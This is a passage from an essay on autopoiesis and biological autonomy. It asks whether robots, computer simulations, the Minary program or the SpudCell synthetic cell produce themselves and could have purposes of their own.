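Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that living material is not enough to give a robot purposes. They take up an argument they first made in 2011 against "tin-can robots". A robot is a tin can if an engineer made its body, sensors, motors and controller and merely connected them. An organism's own activity produces and sustains its materials, control processes and physical structure. Bishop and Nasuto think this gives an organism a stake in its own existence, which a tin can lacks however well it behaves. A creature built from biological parts would still be a tin can without this self-sustaining organisation, even if it avoided predators and looked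 for food exactly as a mouse does.

They support this with a wheeled robot that Nasuto and others built. Living rat neurons on a plate of electrodes received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no evidence of independent agency. But they also hold that behaviour can't show whether a system has anything at stake, so the robot's behaviour is weak support for their view.

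The robot's organisation supports them better. An incubator kept the neurons alive, and the wheels' movements had no effect on whether the neurons survived.

A xenobot is not a tin can in this sense, because it has no separate chassis. The cells that move it also hold it together and close its wounds. People chose how to arrange the cells of the carved xenobots, but the cells then maintained the arrangement. If being arranged by people were enough to make something a tin can, a grafted apple tree would be one too, since a gardener joined its top to its roots.

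Levin would object to the contrast, because he regards the line between organisms and machines as artificial. He and the roboticist Josh Bongard argued in 2021 that people who draw this line usually have older machines in mind, which were rigid and predictable and could not change themselves. Xenobots fit neither category well. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same frog genome can lead to a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings. In the University of Vermont's *Team builds first living robots*, Levin says that xenobots are not frogs, although their DNA is entirely frog DNA. For Levin, "machine" and "organism" are different ways of approaching a system, and we should use whichever helps us understand and influence it.

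Levin is right that we can't sort xenobots by asking whether they are natural or artificial. But Froese and Ziemke don't need that distinction, because their standard is whether a system produces itself. Frog cells do and magnetic rods don't, whether we call the results robots or organisms. Levin disagrees with them about whether a system needs self-production to have goals. He is willing to attribute a small goal to anything that regulates itself towards a set point. His criterion has the advantage of being testable, since we can disturb a system and see whether it recovers. But the test doesn't show whether the recovery matters to the system, which is what Bishop and Nasuto want to know.

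The rods do badly by either standard. When Wyder and colleagues sent a triangle of rods over a ledge, one of its joints broke. It became a triangle again only because a person at the keyboard moved the rods back together.

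## Simulated cells and synthetic cells

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer program in which a ring representing a cell membrane closes again on its own after it breaks. They wrote the program to show how little self-production requires. Chemists have since worked toward self-production with real molecules, and in July 2026 a group at the University of Minnesota announced a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and divides.

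The simulated cell has roughly the right organisation, but it may not really produce anything. The synthetic cell does make real molecules, though people supply many of its most important parts.

### A membrane on a grid

The 1974 program takes place on a grid of squares. At the start, one square contains a catalyst and the others contain units of substrate, the raw material. Units move at random into neighbouring squares, and they change according to three rules:

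1. **Production.** Two units of substrate next to the catalyst can turn into one link, which leaves a square empty. The catalyst does not change.
2. **Bonding.** Neighbouring links can bond. Each link can have at most two bonds, so links form chains, and a chain whose ends meet becomes a ring. Bonded links stop moving.
3. **Decay.** Any link can turn back into two units of substrate.

Substrate can pass through a chain of bonded links, but the catalyst and free links cannot. A ring that forms around the catalyst therefore traps new links inside while letting in the substrate needed to make more.

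Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid has 400 squares. A square ring five squares wide takes 16 links and encloses nine squares.

| Stage | Substrate | Links in the ring | Free links inside | Empty squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 399 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The catalyst has made 18 links, and 16 have formed a ring | 363 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| A link in the ring decays | 365 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| A free link drifts into the gap and bonds at both ends | 365 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
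| The catalyst makes another link | 363 | 16 | 2 | 18 |

The numbers are the same as when the ring first closed, but one link is new. If this continues long enough, new links will replace all the old ones. The ring depends on the catalyst to make links and on itself to keep free links from drifting away before they can repair it.

The published rules did not work. When the engineer Barry McMullin re-implemented the model with Varela in 1997, the free links inside the membrane kept bonding with one another. Once bonded, they could not move to fill the gap when the membrane broke. McMullin and Varela found that the original program had contained another rule, which the 1974 article did not mention. It stopped free links from bonding with one another near the membrane, so some remained available for repairs. In a real cell, something in the chemistry would have to keep repair material available.

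The model also has no rule that produces a catalyst. Rubin and colleagues require a self-producing system to make the components that do the producing. By that standard the simulated cell, a permanent catalyst that surrounds itself with a membrane, does not produce itself.

Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, describes problems that every real cell must solve, such as controlling what crosses its membrane, handling the water that osmosis moves in or out, and capturing energy. On the grid there is no water, bonds take no energy to form, and a rule determines what can cross the membrane.

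### Does the program produce anything?

Later programmers could add a rule for making catalysts, but it would still be doubtful whether the program was producing itself or only simulating something that does. Bishop and Nasuto rely on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and being one. A simulated storm, for example, does not make anyone wet. Similarly, the J. Craig Venter Institute reports on a 2026 computer model of a whole bacterium that predicts how the cell copies its DNA and builds its ribosomes, but the computer running the model contains no ribosomes.

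But a program that simulates adding two numbers does add them, and a program that simulates a chess player does play chess. We need to know whether simulated self-production is also real self-production, or only a representation of it, as simulated rain is of rain.

Maturana and Varela's definition seems to favour addition, because it allows components of any material as long as they have the right properties. But a link on the grid has hardly any properties. It is a symbol in the computer's memory, and it blocks the catalyst only because the program checks a rule before moving anything. A programmer could edit one line to let catalysts through, and the same symbols would no longer form a membrane, whereas nobody can change what an enzyme does in this way without changing the enzyme.

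A defender can reply that the rules are the physics of the grid, and that real cells don't make the laws of physics either. This is a fair reply, and it may show that a pattern in a computer could produce itself within the world of the program. It gives much less support to the idea that a robot could produce itself. If a robot's computer ran a perfect simulated cell, the pattern might maintain itself, but the computer and the robot's motors would still come from a factory.

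### Rosen's circle

The American biologist Robert Rosen thought that no program could have the organisation of a living thing, even in simulation. From 1958 onwards he developed a theory about what makes the makers, which is the question the 1974 program leaves open. His diagram has three processes:

1. Metabolism, *f*, turns materials *A* from outside into products *B*.
2. Repair, Φ, turns some of those products into new *f*.
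3. Replication, β, uses *f* to make new Φ.

Rosen drew two kinds of arrow. One runs from a material to what it becomes, and the other, which matters more, runs from a maker to the process it carries out. In a cell, *f* would be roughly the enzymes that run the metabolism, and Φ the machinery that replaces worn-out enzymes. Since that machinery wears out too, something else, β, has to replace it, and then something has to replace β. Rosen ended the regress by arguing that the metabolism's products, *B*, can serve as β. Every maker is then itself made within the system, and only the materials come from outside. He called such a system *closed to efficient causation*.

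The mathematics behind this last step is simple but odd. Take a particular product *b*. Each possible repair process makes some *f* from it:

Φ(*b*) = *f*

If different repair processes always make different versions of *f* from *b*, we can invert the equation to recover Φ from *f* and *b*. For example, if Φ₁ makes *f*₁ and Φ₂ makes *f*₂, we can infer from *f*₂ that the repair process was Φ₂. If both made *f*₂, we couldn't tell which it was. Rosen treated this inversion as the replication of Φ, but identifying the process that made *f* doesn't produce another copy of that process.

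Rosen later argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that a system closed in this way cannot be completely described as a program. A program builds complicated things from simpler existing ones, but each part of a closed system presupposes the others, so the program would have nowhere to start. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (Navarro-Quiroz, Navarro Quiroz and colleagues, 2026) repeats his conclusion that closure makes organisms impossible to compute and separates them from machines. Jaeger's contrast between organisms and algorithms belongs to the same tradition.

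The conclusion does not follow, because computers routinely handle circular definitions. The equation *x* = 1 + *x*/2 defines *x* in terms of itself, but a program can solve it by starting with 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the answer, 2. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's circle in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can act on other functions and produce them. A computer can compute anything that can be expressed in this language.

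Cells also don't have to solve the circle all at once, because their enzymes come from machinery that earlier enzymes helped to make. A simulation can likewise begin with a stock of enzymes. In 2010 Gabriel Piedrafita and others simulated a small network in which every catalyst decays and the network itself makes more. The network maintained itself if it started with enough catalyst and died out otherwise.

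Rosen's defenders can say that these programs capture only a simplified version of his circle. Even if they are right, his argument limits what a program can be, and a robot is a physical object. The argument also gives chemists no reason to think they can't make a closed system out of molecules. Rosen's diagram is still useful because we can use it to ask where each maker in a system came from.

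### A computer that meets the definition

Mario Villalobos, one of the two philosophers behind the candle-flame objection, argued with Joe Dewhurst in 2018 that a computing system can already meet the enactive definition of autonomy. Their example was a physical Turing machine, a device with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbol under the head and the head's internal state determine what it writes and where it moves, which in turn determine what it reads next. Villalobos and Dewhurst count this loop as operationally closed because it has no first or last step. They also argue that the machine's own structure determines how it responds to a disturbance, as enactive theorists say of organisms.

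The obvious reply is that the head and tape, like the parts of a vacuum cleaner, would exist even if the machine never ran.

This reply creates a problem for enactive theorists. Varela counted the nervous system as closed because the activity of each neuron depends on the activity of others. But signals from neighbouring neurons do not produce a neuron's enzymes and membranes, although some neurons wither without those signals. If dependence among activities is enough for the nervous system, it seems to be enough for the Turing machine too. If it isn't enough, a nervous system is autonomous only as part of a body that produces itself. The second option seems better and does little harm to the theory when it is applied to robots, but it means giving up some of what Varela wanted the wider notion to cover.

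Villalobos and Dewhurst also suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. An ordinary computer's main memory is already precarious in a similar way. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the contents last only because a circuit rewrites them many times a second. But the contents don't build that circuit, and if they vanish, the computer can load them again from a disk.

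### Minary

A proposal from January 2026 claims to go further. Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, describe a small program that they put forward as the first provably self-producing building block for software. In it, several "perspectives" respond to a shared signal, and each has a fixed level of competency on every topic. A response is

response = signal − competency + learned adjustment

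At each step, the program compares every perspective's response with the group's average and moves its adjustment slightly to reduce the difference.

Suppose there are two perspectives and one topic, with invented competencies of 0.9 and 0.5, and the program has not yet learned anything.

| Signal | First response | Second response | Average | Distance from each response up to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
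| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 and −0.2 |

The last column is the same in both rows. The signal affects both perspectives equally, so it drops out when the program subtracts one response from the average, and what the program learns doesn't depend on it. Here the adjustments settle at 0.1 and −0.1, half of each perspective's distance from the average competency. Connor and Defant prove a general version of this result, in which the adjustments may keep fluctuating but their long-run averages depend on the competencies and on how many topics are active at once.

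The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the system produces itself. Connor and Defant reason that the adjustments must come from either the outside signal or the system's internal dynamics, and that since the signal drops out, the system produces itself. But two thermometers in one room would pass this test. If one reads two degrees higher than the other, a program that compares each with their average will learn the same corrections on a hot day as on a cold one, yet the thermometers have not produced themselves.

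In Minary the competencies, which correspond to the thermometers, determine what the adjustments become. The adjustments do nothing to create or preserve the perspectives that have them. Connor and Defant say that perspectives may "die" or be "born" while the pattern of adjustments continues, but nothing in the program creates one. The adjustments are not precarious in any useful sense. If someone set them all to zero, they would drift back towards the same averages, and Connor and Defant acknowledge that the program would still process signals if the adjustments stopped changing.

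They anticipate the objection that updating numbers is not production. They reply that, since no running program makes its own hardware, a stricter standard "would define computational autopoiesis out of existence", and they ask what else self-production in a computer could mean. Perhaps no program produces itself, but a better answer is a program that Walter Fontana and Leo Buss wrote in the 1990s, whose objects were small functions. When two functions met, one acted on the other to produce a new function, which joined the mixture. Some mixtures settled into sets of functions that kept producing one another. In those sets, the functions being produced also did the producing, as Rosen required, although they did not produce the computer that applied them.

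### How SpudCell feeds and divides

Synthetic cells are built from molecules, so there is no doubt that something is really being made. Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart's groups in Minnesota described one, called SpudCell, in a preprint on 2 July 2026. Adamala refused to let her students name it after her and jokingly suggested potatoes, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*.

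SpudCell is a bubble of fatty molecules that contains DNA and PURE, a standard mixture of 36 proteins, ribosomes and other molecules that reads genes to make proteins. An enzyme from a virus copies the DNA. Calles explains in *SpudCell, what is that?* that the DNA has genes for this enzyme and for 31 of the 36 proteins in PURE.

SpudCell gets everything else by feeding. The researchers surround it with smaller bubbles that contain ribosomes, proteins and other supplies but no DNA. SpudCell makes a membrane protein with a tag that sticks to nickel on these bubbles. When a bubble sticks, the two membranes merge and the bubble's contents flow in, so the cell gains both supplies and surface.

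SpudCell lacks the internal scaffold that helps a natural cell divide. Instead, a version of the same membrane protein holds a linker molecule, which holds a large protein called streptavidin. As streptavidin crowds onto the surface, its molecules push one another apart until the membrane bends and a piece of the cell buds off. The researchers have to add both the linker and the streptavidin.

Budding did not work well enough for long experiments, so for most selection tests the researchers divided the cells mechanically. They fed the cells for 12 hours, pushed them through a filter with pores two thousandths of a millimetre wide, and fed them again, for up to five cycles. In one test they mixed ordinary SpudCells with a variant that made more of the feeding protein. Calles reports that the variant grew to about 60 per cent of the population in five generations, and to about 70 per cent when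 food was scarce. The researchers had changed the variant's DNA themselves, because the copying enzyme is too accurate to supply useful mutations.

### What people have to supply

After five rounds the cells are "limping along a little bit", as Engelhart puts it in Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, and nobody yet knows exactly why. One possible reason is that ribosomes deteriorate or become too thinly spread. If a cell neither made nor received new ribosomes, five divisions would leave each descendant with an average of one thirty-second of the original number, about 3 per cent. Feeding makes up for some of this loss.

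Another possible reason is that nothing ensures each daughter cell inherits the whole genome, which consists of seven separate rings of DNA. After five generations, only about 30 per cent of cells still had all seven.

The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* reports that SpudCell's genome, at about 90,000 letters of DNA, is smaller than the 113,000 that biologists had thought a living cell might need. It is so small partly because it has no genes for ribosomes, for the molecules that bring amino acids to them, or for a metabolism that could make the cell's small molecules. Calles estimates that ribosomes and those carrier molecules alone might take another 100 genes. The genome also lacks the gene for EF-Tu, which makes up about half of the protein in the kit by weight.

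SpudCell is therefore much further from self-production than its list of abilities suggests. It makes many of the proteins that make proteins, whereas neither the tetrahedron of rods nor a 3D printer can make its own motors. But ribosomes assemble the proteins, and SpudCell's ribosomes come from *E. coli*. In Rosen's terms, people supply the most important maker. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* reports that Adamala says SpudCells are cells but not alive.

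| Question | The 1974 simulation | SpudCell |
|---|---|---|
| What makes and replaces its parts? | A catalyst that nothing in the program makes; the computer applies the rules | It copies its DNA and makes many of its proteins; people supply ribosomes, lipids and the rest |
| Does it still exist as the same thing when it stops? | The ring decays if production stops while the program runs, but not if somebody pauses the program | Its membrane may last for a while, but its protein-making machinery deteriorates |
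| Where does its standard of success come from? | The programmers, who wanted a ring that mends itself | The team, for most of what it does; its own chemistry sets some of what it needs |
| Does it regulate itself against limits set by its own organisation? | No; links fill gaps by drifting into them | Hardly; its genes set how much feeding protein it makes, whether or not supplies are short |

Other groups are working on the missing pieces. *PURE makes PURE* (2026) describes rebuilding the protein-making kit from proteins the kit had made. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (2026) describes bubbles that copy their DNA and make membrane lipids. At first about 8 per cent did both, and better DNA raised this to about 30 per cent. Making ribosomes entirely from such a kit's own products remains difficult, according to *A self-replicating artificial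 module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* (2026).

Shirt-Ediss argued in 2016 that genes, membrane and metabolism would probably not form a working cell if researchers developed them separately and combined them at the end. SpudCell is some evidence against this, since its makers combined separate systems and the resulting cell completed five cycles. But its trouble distributing DNA is the kind of problem he had in mind, because the systems work individually but are badly coordinated.

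### Would a designed cell have purposes of its own?

Suppose chemists design a cell that makes its own ribosomes, enzymes and membrane from sugar and simple salts, and divides without help. They choose every gene and build the first cell because a company wants it to produce a drug.

On Froese and Ziemke's theory, the synthetic cell's origin would not count against its having purposes of its own, and sugar would be food for it just as it is for *E. coli*. In Kant's terms, the cell would be both a product of art and a natural purpose, a combination Kant thought impossible. It would be a product of art because its designers, like a watchmaker, had an idea of the whole before they made the parts. It would be a natural purpose because the parts would then produce one another, as the parts of a tree do.

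Existing bacteria show that a designer's purposes can differ from a cell's. Since the late 1970s, engineers have made *E. coli* produce human insulin. The bacterium has no use for insulin, and making it takes energy and material, so cells that lose the gene tend to outgrow those that keep it. Producing insulin is the purpose of the company that grows the bacteria. If *E. coli* has purposes at all, getting sugar is one of them, and it still has that purpose after engineers add the insulin gene.

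Something in a fully designed cell could be its own in this way, even if the designers chose what the cell needs as well as what it makes, because designers don't always know what a part is for. At the J. Craig Venter Institute, researchers made a minimal bacterium by removing as many genes as they could from a natural one without killing it. Soufi reports in *The Cell Built from Scratch That Will Change How Biology Is Engineered* that about 90 of its 452 protein-coding genes have no known function. Many of them are there because the cell dies or grows badly without them. The researchers had no specific function in mind for these genes, so whatever the genes do for the cell can't come from the researchers' intentions.

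A need can belong to a cell even if somebody deliberately added it. In 2015 George Church's group at Harvard redesigned several essential enzymes in *E. coli* to work only if they contained an artificial amino acid, so that the bacteria couldn't survive outside the laboratory. This need is in enzymes that the bacterium makes itself and that keep it alive, whereas the device that melts a vacuum cleaner's circuits is an attachment that someone could remove.

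Theories that base functions on a history of selection would treat the first designed cell like the accidental duplicate of *E. coli*. Its new parts would have no functions until generations of competition had selected them. But from the start, the cell would starve without sugar, so its needs can't depend on that history.

So being designed does not disqualify the cell, and if a bacterium has purposes, the designed cell has them too. Anyone who thinks a bacterium's survival is no more a goal than a candle flame's will say the same about the designed cell. Building such a cell would not settle the dispute, because it would show that people can produce the organisation, which both sides could already accept.

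Froese and Ziemke would also have to decide whether constitutive autonomy is enough by itself to give a system purposes. A good test would be a designed cell that made feeding proteins at a constant rate, however short of nutrients it was. By their definitions, it could be constitutively autonomous without being adaptive, so it might have a purpose but could not make sense of its surroundings.

### A robot made of designed cells

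Whether such cells would give a robot purposes of its own depends largely on how the robot used them. A robot that carried them in a tank to generate electricity would be like EcoBot, a machine containing living things that did not make it. The cells might have purposes, but these would not become the robot's.

It would be different if the cells made and kept replacing the robot's muscles, skin and sensors, and if the robot's movements brought in the food the cells needed. The whole body would then depend on the robot's actions, and Froese and Ziemke would have no reason to deny it constitutive autonomy just because engineers had designed it. If the robot also detected when food was running low and went to look for more, it would meet their condition for sense-making.

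The robot could still work for its owner while having goals of its own, just as a sheepdog has its own needs and also follows a shepherd's whistle. It might be far less capable than a Waymo car, but it could get hungry while working, and its owner could not leave it in a cupboard for a year or restore it from a backup after it had starved.

Engineers may therefore have little reason to build a self-producing robot. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford University, points out in Scientific American that many uses of synthetic biology don't need a cell that rebuilds itself. His laboratory's test for contaminated water, for example, has to change colour only once. A cleaning robot has to work more often than that, but most buyers would probably still prefer one that doesn't die when left unattended.
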